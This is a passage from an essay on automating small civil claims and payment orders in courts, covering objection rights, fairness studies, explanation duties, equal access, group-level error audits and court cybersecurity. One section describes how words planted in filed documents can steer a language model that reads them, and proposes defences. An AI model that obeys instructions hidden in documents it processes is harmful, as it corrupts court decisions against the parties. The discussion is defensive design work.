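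With an opt-out, the debtor has to ask for a judge before she knows the result. A café owner who is sure she owes nothing may see no reason to ask. An opt-out could work between two companies with legal departments, but it's a poor choice for anyone who goes to court once in a lifetime.

The German and European payment order procedures let people object after the order is made, when they know what's at stake. Those who agree with the order can just pay. But the burden of objecting still falls on the debtor, who is often an individual facing a phone company, utility or loan collector. The Council of Europe notes that such companies file many of the small money claims. That burden is acceptable only if objecting takes about a minute.

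A party's silence can also decide a contested case. In California's civil courts, a judge's tentative ruling appears the day before the hearing and stands unless a party asks for oral argument, as Kolmogorov Law explains. One day may be enough for a lawyer who is waiting for the ruling, but it would be far too short for a café owner who receives notice by post.

An ordinary appeal is the worst of the four as a check on a program. The loser may need to pay a fee, find a lawyer and identify a legal error, and the appeal court may not reconsider questions of fact, such as whether the coffee arrived.

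It seems best to let parties object after an automated decision on an undefended debt, and to require their consent beforehand for a contested claim. A debtor who can show that the notice letter never reached her should still be able to object after the deadline.

### Why the judge should start again

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes being able to appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. The protection this gives parties depends on what the judge is allowed to do.

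Suppose the café owner paid €800 in cash, but the program ordered her to pay the full €2,000 because the file showed no payment. A judge who defers to the program would uphold the order because it was reasonable given the information the program had. In a fresh hearing, a human judge decides again how much she owes, without deferring to the automated result. That judge can look at her receipt and order her to pay €1,200.

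The burden of proof changes too. In a fresh hearing, the wholesaler has to prove that it delivered the coffee. Under deferential review, the owner has to prove that the program was wrong, which is hard if she can't find out how it works.

Appeal courts usually have good reason to defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, because the judge heard the witnesses. That reason does not apply when a program issued an undefended order without a judge hearing anyone.

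A program's proven record is a weak reason for a judge to defer to it when someone objects, because its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy in contested cases. Suppose 1% of 10,000 orders are wrong. If 60% of the 100 people with wrong orders object, and so do 5% of the other 9,900, the judge gets 555 objections, of which 60 are justified. That's about 11%, so a judge who relied on the 99% accuracy figure would greatly underestimate the chance that an objection is justified.

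Judges' time is a more serious problem, since 555 hearings at an hour each would take more than a third of a judge's year, and some debtors will object only to stall. But a fresh decision doesn't require a long hearing. If both sides agree, the judge can decide from the receipt and the invoice, and a debtor who stalled can pay interest for the delay. As with the agentic referee, the judge should read the parties' evidence before the program's order, or not read the order at all.

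### Do people think a machine can be fair?

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how Americans rate the fairness of human and AI judges. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 people a short story about a man called John Smith. He wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and he lost in every version.

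Three other details varied at random: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got to speak, and whether the decision was interpretable. "Interpretable" meant that the judge or algorithm followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered. It didn't mean that John received written reasons.

People rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points and interpretability raised them by 0.31. The gap between human and algorithm was about the same for the camera as for the prison sentence, which is surprising if people mainly object to machines in serious cases.

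In March 2021, they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 this time, while a hearing and interpretability again added about 0.29 each. These average ratings follow from their regression results:

| | No hearing | Hearing | Not interpretable | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

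An algorithm that held a hearing scored lower than a human who did not. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference only when they compared an algorithm that had both advantages with a human who had neither. If a court gives both kinds of judge the same procedure, people will still prefer the human. The finding of no significant difference is more relevant to a choice between an AI hearing and a rushed human decision on paper, which is a realistic choice for small debts.

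Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John had a chance to speak for only 2%. They acknowledge that these shares depend on strong, untestable assumptions. They suggest that proof of an algorithm's accuracy could eventually close the gap. That may be optimistic, because the stories already described both the human and the algorithm as very accurate, and many people apparently didn't believe this about the algorithm. Real accuracy figures might persuade them better than a sentence in a story.

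Nobody in these experiments had lost a real case, and no version offered John a human judge after the algorithm's decision. So the experiments don't test the on-the-loop model with a right to object, where the results could be quite different.

Attitudes also vary between people and between uses of AI. A 2024 US study, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. *The Rule of Law or Robots* reports a national survey in Kenya, where people found it no less legitimate for a judge to rely on legal research done by a computer than by a human assistant. People may care more about who decides a case than about who does the research.

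Small claims in Europe need to be studied separately. The University of Nicosia (2025) has studied how the public in England and Wales, Germany and Cyprus views rapid AI-assisted decisions in these cases, but it doesn't appear to have published the figures.

Some people won't accept automated legal decisions no matter how much they improve. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the law professor Eugene Volokh notes that these people may think human dignity requires a fellow human to hear their claim. A right to object at least gives them a human judge if they use it.

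None of this measures whether the decisions are right. Chen and colleagues warn that people might rate a process as fair even if the court held long hearings that could never change the result, or gave soothing but false explanations. This would do extra damage in an on-the-loop system, because someone who thinks a wrong order is fair has less reason to object to it. If a friendlier letter raises satisfaction and lowers objections, a court should therefore be suspicious until an audit confirms that errors have fallen too.

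### The right to an explanation

EU law gives people two rights to an explanation, which cover different cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the one in the AI Act. This right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

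This fits a judge in the loop well, because someone takes a decision on the basis of a draft. But a judge could argue that the draft was only one influence among many. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* would support that argument, because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, though Article 86 itself doesn't contain the word. The European Commission's *Article 86* page explains that the right doesn't apply where other EU law already provides it. Because the right depends on the high-risk classification, it probably can't help anyone before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

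The other right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc thought the case for such a right had become the stronger one even before the CJEU settled the matter in February 2025.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to explain the assessment properly. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling (C-203/22), Dun & Bradstreet has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because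 hardly anyone could understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may also be appropriate.

Companies can't refuse to disclose information just by citing trade secrets. They have to give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. This is awkward when the court itself runs the program, because it would be ruling on its own supplier's secrets. A different court, or at least a judge with no role in the program, should decide.

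Telling people what would have changed the result is particularly useful for a payment order. A café owner who reads "If the file had shown a payment of €2,000 before 28 September, the program would not have issued this order" knows exactly what to look for. Chen and colleagues point out that people can sometimes game a system they understand, as drivers might by repainting their cars if an algorithm fined red ones more heavily. The risk is small with debtors, because a debtor who responds by paying the debt isn't gaming the system. But a claimant might, so the exact referral thresholds should stay confidential.

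A practical weakness of both rights is that people have to ask. The GDPR normally gives the organisation a month to answer, but a German debtor has only two weeks to oppose a payment order, so the explanation could arrive too late to use. The court should therefore put the explanation in its first letter, which would also help debtors who trade as companies and have no rights under the GDPR.

### Can a language model give reasons?

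A court could have a language model write that explanation. Whether the model's text counts as the reasons for the decision depends on what made the decision.

If fixed rules produced the order, the model only has to turn a record into readable sentences. The record might show a due date of 1 July, no payment and 92 days of interest. The text counts as reasons if it matches the record. Ordinary software can check the dates and sums, though a fixed template would be safer still.

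When a judge decides a case and a model drafts the written reasons, those reasons are the judge's, provided the judge has read them, checked them against the file and would defend them.

The difficult case is a model that both decides and explains, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the explanation has to cover the procedure the organisation actually applied, so a plausible story isn't enough. Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims*, examine the further risk of invented facts in online dispute resolution, though they also find a model's flexibility attractive.

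Defenders of machine-written reasons can fairly point out that human judges rationalise too. A judge may decide on instinct and look for arguments later, and an appeal court checks only whether the written reasons support the result. This rules out any requirement that reasons give a full history of the decision. But the duty to give lawful reasons still limits what a judge can decide, whereas a model may be able to write an equally convincing judgment for the other side.

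A court can partly test whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones by rerunning it on 200 closed claims with one fact changed in each. The result should change when the court alters the fact that the model gave as decisive, for instance by adding a payment, but not when it alters something irrelevant, such as the café's name. If the model still orders payment after the payment appears in the file, its stated reason wasn't the real one. Passing the test doesn't prove that the reasons are complete, so a human judge should still decide contested claims and explain the decisions. For undefended debts, it's simpler to keep the language model out of the decision.

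### A one-page notice

Here is a draft for the coffee claim, with invented details. The court issued the order on 1 October 2026 and posted it the next day.

| Part of the letter | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | You must pay Adler Coffee €2,080.33 unless you object by 16 November 2026. |
| Who decided | A computer program issued this order. No judge has read the claim. Judge Huber supervises the program. |
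| Information used | Adler Coffee's claim form of 28 September, invoice 1147 and a delivery note of 1 June. The program had no information from you. |
| Reasons | Invoice 1147 for €2,000 was due on 1 July, and Adler Coffee reports no payment. We added 92 days' interest at 8% a year (€40.33) and the court fee (€40). |
| What would change the result | If the file had shown a payment, you would owe less or nothing. If it had shown a complaint about the coffee, a judge would have decided the claim. |
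| How to object | Tick the box below and return this page, object online, or call us. It's free, and you don't need a reason or a lawyer. |
| If you object | You don't have to pay for now. Adler Coffee must prove its claim to a judge, who will start again and ignore this order. If you lose, you will owe more interest and perhaps further costs. |
| If you do nothing | The order becomes final. Adler Coffee can then ask for your bank account to be frozen. |
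| If this letter came late | If you received it after 17 October, tell us. You will have 30 days from the day it reached you. |

The letter gives a calendar date because people make mistakes when counting days from delivery. The warning about further costs will put some people off objecting, but leaving it out would be dishonest.

Before using the letter, the court should test it on people who have never dealt with a court by asking them what happens if they do nothing. If a fifth of them get this wrong, the letter needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

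The court should also find out why debtors stay silent. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that no UK study of the justice system had measured how AI-assisted processes affect individuals, so the court can't look up the answer. It could have someone phone or visit 200 randomly chosen silent debtors each year before enforcement begins. If 30 of them never saw the letter, the court is treating about one in seven silent debtors as having accepted an order they don't know about.

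## Keeping access equal

Suppose the wholesaler gets the same payment order against two cafés by mistake, and neither owes the money. One owner has a lawyer, who objects the same afternoon. The other runs her café alone, reads little German and does her paperwork on an old phone. The program treats both claims the same way, but the second owner is much more likely to end up paying.

A court should ask separately who can use its system, whose cases the system gets wrong, and who can afford to reach a human judge. Doing well on one of these doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. A website that everyone finds easy to use can send cases to a program that misreads handwritten receipts. Even a very accurate program will issue a few wrong orders, and someone who receives one may be unable to pay to challenge it.

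### Who can use the system

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that only 56% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had at least basic digital skills in 2023. Many of the others own a phone but may not be able to photograph a receipt, convert it to the right format and upload it before the page times out.

Many people also have no lawyer to do this for them. In England and Wales, 58% of defendants who contested civil claims in the last quarter of 2025 had no lawyer, compared with 20% of claimants in those cases, based on figures in the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Only the claimant had a lawyer in 41% of these cases, and only the defendant in 3%. In the United States, fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

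| Barrier | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | The debtor can't open the online form | A paper form and a court counter, at the same cost and speed |
| Disability | A screen reader can't read the scanned invoice | Accessible formats, help by phone and more time on request |
| Language | The debtor doesn't realise that she has to reply | Translations tested on native speakers |
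| Low literacy | She can read the letter but can't write an answer | Assisted filing, in which a trained person writes it for her |
| Unstable address | The letter goes to a room she left in March | A second attempt by phone or text before enforcement |

Courts can easily promise that people may object on paper, but it is hard to give those people equal access. If staff need three weeks to type in a posted objection, the program may issue an enforcement order in the meantime. The court can print a barcode on the form and have the post room scan it on arrival, so that the program stops before anyone reads the objection.

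With assisted filing, the helper has to read the answer back to the litigant before sending it. This is especially important if a language model wrote the answer, since it might turn "I think I paid some of that" into an admission that the litigant owes the rest. A fluent translation can also get a crucial verb wrong, so the court should test each translation as carefully as the original letter. Nobody should lose a case because they followed a faulty official translation.

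For debtors with unstable addresses, Pew Charitable Trusts mentions GPS checks on the people who deliver court papers. A GPS record would stop them from inventing a visit, but it wouldn't prove that the debtor still lives at the address.

### More people file, but few win

The optimistic case for AI in civil courts starts with people who never bring their claims to court. Giacalone (2026), in *Not a Robot Judge*, argues that the real problem in many countries is that courts are too expensive, slow and complicated for ordinary users, not that machines judge people. In England and Wales, the median small claim took 41 weeks to reach trial in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). Someone who is owed £300 for a broken washing machine may reasonably give up. A program that decided the claim in a week would give that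 person a practical way to pursue it.

There's little direct evidence on whether automated decisions would have this effect. But AI has already made it cheaper to write a claim, and two American research projects have studied the effects.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which at least one side had no lawyer stayed around 11% for almost two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector seems reliable, as it wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period.

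In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found a similar rise, but largely from the same court records, so this isn't independent confirmation. Cohen-Sasson also compared complaints whose style suggested AI drafting with others that people without lawyers had written in the same period. The AI-style complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with AI-style complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others. People who filed AI-style complaints didn't win more often either, although there were too few judgments to compare win rates properly.

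Neither project proves that AI caused the rise, nor do the dismissal figures prove that it made anyone's complaint worse. Perhaps people with weak claims used to give up and now file. But some people have clearly been harmed by trusting a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges warned or punished people for citing false or misstated precedents.

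Cohen-Sasson calls the gain "access to drafting", which is different from getting a remedy. Access to drafting can still be worth having, because some people want a court to hear them even if they lose, and more claims will produce more wins if the win rate stays the same. The poorest claimants seem to have gained less than others, since the share of self-represented claimants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But self-represented filings rose by more than half, so the number with a waiver probably still grew by about 30%.

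The growth came almost entirely from people who sue. According to Shah and Levy, cases in which only the claimant had no lawyer rose from about 19,700 a year to 39,200, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. Most American debt cases are in state courts, where the pattern may differ, but these figures show no sign that chatbots have helped many people defend themselves.

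A court could easily make things worse by training a screening program on these outcomes. The program might learn that AI-sounding prose predicts dismissal, then penalize people who used a free chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Writing style shouldn't affect how the court handles a claim.

### Companies that sue in bulk

Companies with thousands of claims will probably be the heaviest users of a cheap, fast court. In Massachusetts, nine companies filed more than three quarters of the 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026). Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) reports that the ten biggest filers in Connecticut increased their share of debt cases from 64% in 2019 to 80% in 2024. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of the 2025 debt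 cases in the four states with data.

People sued for debt rarely answer. Worledge and colleagues cite a response rate of 6% for debt cases in Los Angeles, and the Debt Collection Lab found that fewer than 4% of people sued for debt in Oregon file an answer. In England and Wales, 93% of the 1.2 million county court judgments in 2025 were default judgments, as were 94% of those in the second quarter of 2026.

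Many people pay or settle without ever getting a judgment, so the figure doesn't mean that 94% of defendants ignored the claim. The 1,118,000 default judgments in 2025 equalled about 58% of the claims filed that year. American figures usually give default judgments as a share of lawsuits rather than of all judgments. Courts issued default judgments in more than 70% of debt cases where data existed, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Effects of Debt Lawsuits on Civil Courts—and Consumers—Obscured by Lack of Data* (2020).

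David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, explains in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has lowered the cost of each extra claim, so debt buyers can profit from suing over smaller balances. Suppose a company owns 10,000 debts of €150 each and expects to collect on 40% of them, which makes each claim worth €60 on average. The company won't sue if each claim costs €70, but it will sue over all 10,000 debts if an automated court lowers that cost to €20. If 4% of its claims have major defects, as in Los Angeles, 400 people now face a claim that should fail, even though the company's records and the court's accuracy are no worse than before.

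It's uncertain how much of the recent growth in claims is due to AI. The National Center for State Courts, an American research body, suggested that AI might be partly responsible, but US household debt is also at a record high. In England and Wales, the ministry thinks the latest rise probably comes from private parking charges.

Bulk claimants also learn from each rejected batch how to word the next one, while a debtor sees only one letter.

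Automation can also work against careless bulk claimants. In 2026, Virginia and Washington passed laws requiring claimants to file documents such as a recent statement, and courts to check them. The Pew Charitable Trusts warn that courts in California, Connecticut and Minnesota may not check such documents thoroughly despite similar rules. A program can at least scan every file, so a court that used one to check these documents could be stricter with debt buyers than an overworked clerk.

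Some of the best protections don't require the debtor to reply. Virginia now automatically shields $1,000 in a debtor's bank account from collection, without anyone having to go to court. Unlike better wording, this helps people who never open the letter. Such a protection would normally require legislation, as would charging bulk claimants an extra €3 per claim to fund a debtors' helpline.

### A machine for some and a judge for others

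A court could end up sending poor people to a fast program and people with lawyers to a judge, even if nobody planned it. Suppose a program decides small claims for free within a week, a judge costs €100 and takes nine months, and everyone can choose between them. A cleaner who is owed €400 in wages needs the money for this month's rent, so she picks the program. When her employer has a case that matters more to the company, its lawyer asks for a judge.

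After a few years, hardly anyone on the machine track has a lawyer. The program's mistakes then rarely reach an appeal court, because the people who would know how to appeal are not on that track. Politicians may also hear fewer complaints, because the people with the best connections never use the program.

Still, the program might leave the cleaner better off than she is today. If her only realistic alternative is to write off the €400, banning the program in the name of equality would leave her with nothing. The two-track objection is strongest where people could previously get a judge and now can't, or have to pay for one.

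Choosing a human judge shouldn't carry a penalty, such as a higher fee, a greater risk of paying the other side's costs, or the loss of a place in the queue. It's much harder to make the judge as fast as the program. A court can set a maximum wait, say eight weeks, and reserve some of the judges' time that automation saves for people who ask for a judge. If the wait exceeds the maximum, the program stops taking new claims until the judges catch up, so the court can't expand automation by letting the human service get worse.

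The court should also record who asks for a judge. If 12% of people with lawyers ask but only 2% of people without lawyers do, the two groups' disputes may differ, or people without lawyers may not know they can ask. Phoning fifty people who didn't ask would be a simple way to find out.

### Whose cases the program gets wrong

Suppose a court won't accept a program that gets more than 2% of its decisions wrong. It tests one on cases involving 10,000 parties, of whom 20% have no lawyer, and counts the parties who get a wrong decision:

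| | Parties | Error rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lawyer | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Without a lawyer | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1.6% | 160 |

The program's average error rate of 1.6% is within the limit the court set. But people without lawyers, who make up a fifth of the parties, suffer half of the errors, and their error rate is twice that limit.

The average also depends on who comes to court. If each group's error rate stays the same, the average exceeds 2% once more than a third of the parties have no lawyer. In California, 95% to 99% of debt defendants have no lawyer, according to the Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*, so the average among debt defendants there would be at least 3.85%. The same program could therefore pass its test in a commercial court and fail badly in a debt court. The 2% ceiling should apply to each group separately.

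A failed test doesn't automatically mean that a judge should take over those cases. A lawyer's objection names the invoice and the date of payment, while a person without a lawyer may send a blurred photo and three pages about the wholesaler's behaviour. Judges may also find the second kind of file harder. If judges get 6% of these files wrong, sending them all to a judge would increase the errors, and the court would do better to help people write clearer objections. The court can find this out only by testing its judges on the same files.

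### Checking each group

A random audit isn't enough to find such differences. Of 650 randomly chosen decisions, about 130 would concern people without lawyers. If five of those were wrong, the group's true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%, so the court couldn't tell whether the rate was above the ceiling.

The judge can get a more precise error rate for people without lawyers, without reading more files, by drawing 325 from each group. If 13 of the 325 decisions about people without lawyers are wrong, the plausible range narrows to between just over 2% and just under 7%, which is enough to conclude that the program fails. To calculate the overall rate, the statistician then has to weight each group by its actual share of decisions, because a simple average of this sample would be 2.5% instead of 1.6%.

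A random sample can easily miss errors that affect a small group. If 2% of the parties need an interpreter, a random sample of 650 contains about 13 of them. Even if the program got 10% of their cases wrong, there would be about a 25% chance of finding no errors among those 13. Those errors would also add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, too little to notice easily.

A court often can't record the characteristics it cares about. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and health, and people may not want to tell a court about them anyway. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. The court still has several options:

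- **Use what it already knows.** Its files show who has a lawyer, who filed on paper, who asked for an interpreter and whose letters came back.
- **Change one detail.** Worledge and colleagues reran their Default Assistant with defendants' names that people associate with different races and genders, and found no meaningful difference in its accuracy.
- **Compare areas.** Census figures can show whether errors are more common in districts where many people speak another language at home.
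- **Ask for volunteers.** A separate statistics office can survey people who agree to take part, and give the court only the totals.

Each of these methods can miss something. The name test shows only whether the program reacts to the name itself. If people from one community move more often and the program relies on old addresses, they will get more wrong orders whatever their names. Area figures can mislead because the people with wrong orders may not be the ones who speak another language. Volunteers are probably easier to reach than the people the court most needs to hear from. It would be sensible to combine at least two methods and to read more files wherever one shows a gap.

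As in the trial before launch, the court shouldn't treat its own past decisions as the correct answers. If it has long been too quick to rule against people without lawyers, a program that makes the same mistake will look accurate when compared with those decisions.

### The impact assessment in the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, among others, to assess how most kinds of high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use one. A court that issues payment orders with AI would have to describe:

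1. the procedure in which it will use the program
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which people and groups the program is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
5. how human oversight will work
6. what the court will do if the harm occurs, including who is responsible and how people can complain

It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. It must update the assessment if the facts change, but it can reuse parts of an earlier one for a similar system and needn't repeat what its data protection assessment already covers.

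The third and fourth points are the most useful here. For the third, "people without lawyers, people who file on paper and people who have moved in the past year" is a better answer than "the general public" because it gives an auditor groups to sample.

Article 27 is weak because it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require the court to wait for approval. A court could acknowledge in its assessment that people without lawyers may suffer more errors, list an email address for complaints, and start using the program. The article itself doesn't require the court to publish the assessment either.

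JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, goes further and wants anyone who brings AI into the justice system to start from a goal such as equal and effective access, and to pause, redesign or stop the project if it poses significant risks to human rights or the rule of law. A court can apply this by setting numerical limits under the sixth point. For example, if more than 2% of decisions are wrong for any listed group, the program stops deciding that group's cases until the court has found out why. The six headings would also be worth using for purely rule-based software, even where the Act doesn't apply.

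### Who benefits from a more efficient court?

Sönmez (2026), in *Algorithmic Neutrality or Digital Inequality*, would probably find these audits and assessments inadequate. Sönmez compares court AI with investor-state arbitration, in which foreign companies can bring claims against governments, while governments can only defend themselves. When critics called this unfair, reformers proposed codes of conduct, more transparency and a way to appeal, but the basic imbalance remained. Sönmez sees the same pattern in courts, where the usual response to worries about inequality is an impact assessment, a technical audit or a promise of human oversight. The debate then shifts from who gains from the system to how to manage it.

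The article is conceptual and offers no data on courts. Its comparison is also limited, because a debtor can sue a company too, at least in theory. But the criticism is persuasive for bulk debt claims. Even if the program in the earlier example made no mistakes, the debt buyer would still sue 10,000 people it would otherwise have left alone, and no audit would find anything wrong.

It's fair to say that most of those people owe the money, and that cheap collection also helps small creditors like the coffee wholesaler. But whether a society wants courts to collect every €150 debt is a political choice, and a court shouldn't make it by accident when it buys software. Sönmez proposes giving people a way to question the system's purpose as well as its performance. In practice, debt advisers and small businesses could help decide which claims to automate before the court signs a contract.

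A court also has to decide how to use the time it saves. Worledge and colleagues mention that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit second-hand evidence, even though this would make manual review more expensive. If the Default Assistant frees enough staff time for this stricter review, debt buyers will have to provide better evidence. If the court uses the time to approve more claims per day, most of the benefit will go to the companies that file them.

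## Securing the system and keeping it under the court's control

Audits, referral triggers and error counts only work if the program runs the rules that the judges approved and its records accurately show what it did. Security is therefore part of a fair trial as well as an IT responsibility. An intruder who alters one setting can affect every claim the program handles, while a bribed judge can corrupt only the cases in one courtroom.

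Suppose a fraudster breaks into the court's system and switches off the rule that sends doubtful addresses to a judge, but only for one company. The company then files 300 invented claims. With an audit of 650 claims a year, the judge would read about 22 of the invented ones and would probably notice that the addresses don't match the population register. But if the fraudster can also delete the 300 claims from the list that the statistician samples, the judge reads none of them and the figures look normal.

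Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022) argue in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* that an attacker can also halt or completely hijack a mostly automated court, unless the court can go back to manual work. They argue that neither can happen to a court that uses little automation.

### What an intruder could damage

| Asset | What an intruder could do | Who suffers | Can the court repair it? |
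|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed files | Copy them | A witness or abuse victim whose address gets out | No, because it can't make them secret again |
| Evidence | Replace or delete a document | A party who loses on false facts | Yes, if it has an untouched copy |
| The model and its rules | Change a rate, a threshold or the training data | Everyone whose claim the program then decides | Usually, by restoring the approved version and recalculating |
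| Judges' credentials | Sign orders or approve changes as the judge | Debtors who receive forged orders that look genuine | Yes, but it must recheck everything signed with them |
| Audit logs | Delete or rewrite entries | Anyone whose wrong order the court can no longer find | Only from a separate copy |
| The enforcement link | Send false instructions to banks | A café that can't pay its staff | It can return the money but can't undo the consequences |

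Sealed files can be the most dangerous to lose. According to TechRadar's *US federal court work hit after BAE Systems cyberattack*, intruders took almost 30,000 protection orders from the Arizona Supreme Court, allegedly after an employee clicked a malicious link. A court that handles only small debts has fewer such secrets, but its files still show who is short of money and where they bank.

A judge's login is more valuable to an intruder when the judge is on the loop. An intruder with a supervising judge's login might be able to change a rule that applies to thousands of orders, whereas one with an in-the-loop judge's login has to sign false orders one at a time. Changing such a rule should therefore require more than one login.

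The logs deserve more protection than courts usually give them. After an attack, a court that can't trust its log has to recheck everything since the last reliable backup, when it might otherwise have to recheck only the orders from one night.

### Documents that influence the model

A court has to accept documents from anyone, including people with a strong interest in the result. This is a particular problem for language models, which receive both their instructions and the documents as text and don't always keep the two apart. Words in a filed document may therefore influence what the model does, and a person reading the page may not notice them. Having a judge in the loop doesn't solve this, because the resulting draft can look ordinary.

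The court should treat every filing as untrusted, even one from a respected law firm, since the firm may have passed on a client's document without examining it. The model that reads documents should have no power to issue orders, change settings or open other files. It can output a fixed set of facts, such as the due date, the sum and the address. Ordinary software then compares these with the claim form and the public registers, and sends the claim to a judge if anything doesn't match.

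These precautions limit the damage but don't guarantee that the facts are right, because a document could still lead the model to report the wrong sum. The court therefore still needs to audit original documents at random. It also shouldn't automatically punish a party for suspicious text, since the party may have copied it from a chatbot without understanding it.

Rule-based software that reads only numbers from a form doesn't have this weakness, but it accepts false numbers as readily as true ones.

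### Attacks on court records

On 7 August 2025, the US federal judiciary announced extra protection for its case management system after cyberattacks "of a sophisticated and persistent nature". Most documents in the system are public, but attackers may want the sealed ones, according to the announcement, *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (US Courts, 2025). The sealed documents include indictments and arrest warrants (Misra and Satter, 2025, *US federal court filing system breached in sweeping cyberattack, Politico reports*), and a suspect who reads a warrant before the police arrive can leave the country.

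The judiciary had already added security procedures in 2021, after an apparent compromise of the same system. Bloomberg Government's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* reports that the 2025 attackers exploited vulnerabilities similar to those used in 2020. The courts are now working on replacing the system. *PACER Fees Will Rise To Fund Cyber Defense Upgrades* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the upgrade could cost $800 million and that the judiciary will charge the public more for electronic access to records to help cover it.

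In England and Wales, the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for people who can't afford one, discovered an attack on its online services on 23 April 2025. By then, the attackers had been inside for almost four months. According to the agency's annual report, quoted in the Law Gazette, they broke in during December 2024 and first stole data in January 2025. On 16 May, the agency found that the attack was much larger than it had thought. The government learned this from the attackers, according to the Commons statement in Parallel Parliament's *Legal Aid Agency* (2025).

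The stolen data may include applicants' addresses, criminal history and debts, according to the Legal Aid Agency (2025). Establishing whose data it was took much longer. Civil Service World's *MPs grill Legal Aid Agency over cyberattack that prompted system shutdown* reports that the agency's deputy chief executive told MPs it had 48 systems with 120 components, each holding some of the data. Almost 18 months after the discovery, the Legal Aid Agency (2026) announced that the thieves had also taken about 250,000 records from before 2007, the earliest from 1978, and some probation data. The courts minister Sarah Sackman (2026) told Parliament in *Legal Aid Agency Cyber-Security Incident* that no complete case record was affected and that there was no indication that anyone had published or shared the data.

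Both attacks breached records rather than automated judgments, and neither the US judiciary nor the British government has reported that an intruder changed the outcome of a case. Someone who can copy a file can't necessarily alter it, and spies and extortionists have more use for secrets than for altering a payment order against a café. But a fraudster would have an obvious reason to alter orders, and these attacks suggest that an intruder could have months to do it.

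One recommended protection for automated orders is a delay of five or six weeks before enforcement. That gives a judge time to find an ordinary fault, but it's far too short if intruders go unnoticed for four months. At a British water company, an intruder went undetected for about 20 months, according to Mondaq's *Fine Of Nearly £1m By ICO Against South Staffordshire*. The company was actively monitoring only about 5% of its IT systems.

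AI is also making attacks easier. The government-backed International AI Safety Report 2026 found that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition it describes, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, and the report does not conclude which side will benefit more. Courts with old software are at a disadvantage either way, because finding a weakness takes less time than replacing the system that contains it.

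### Safeguards in order

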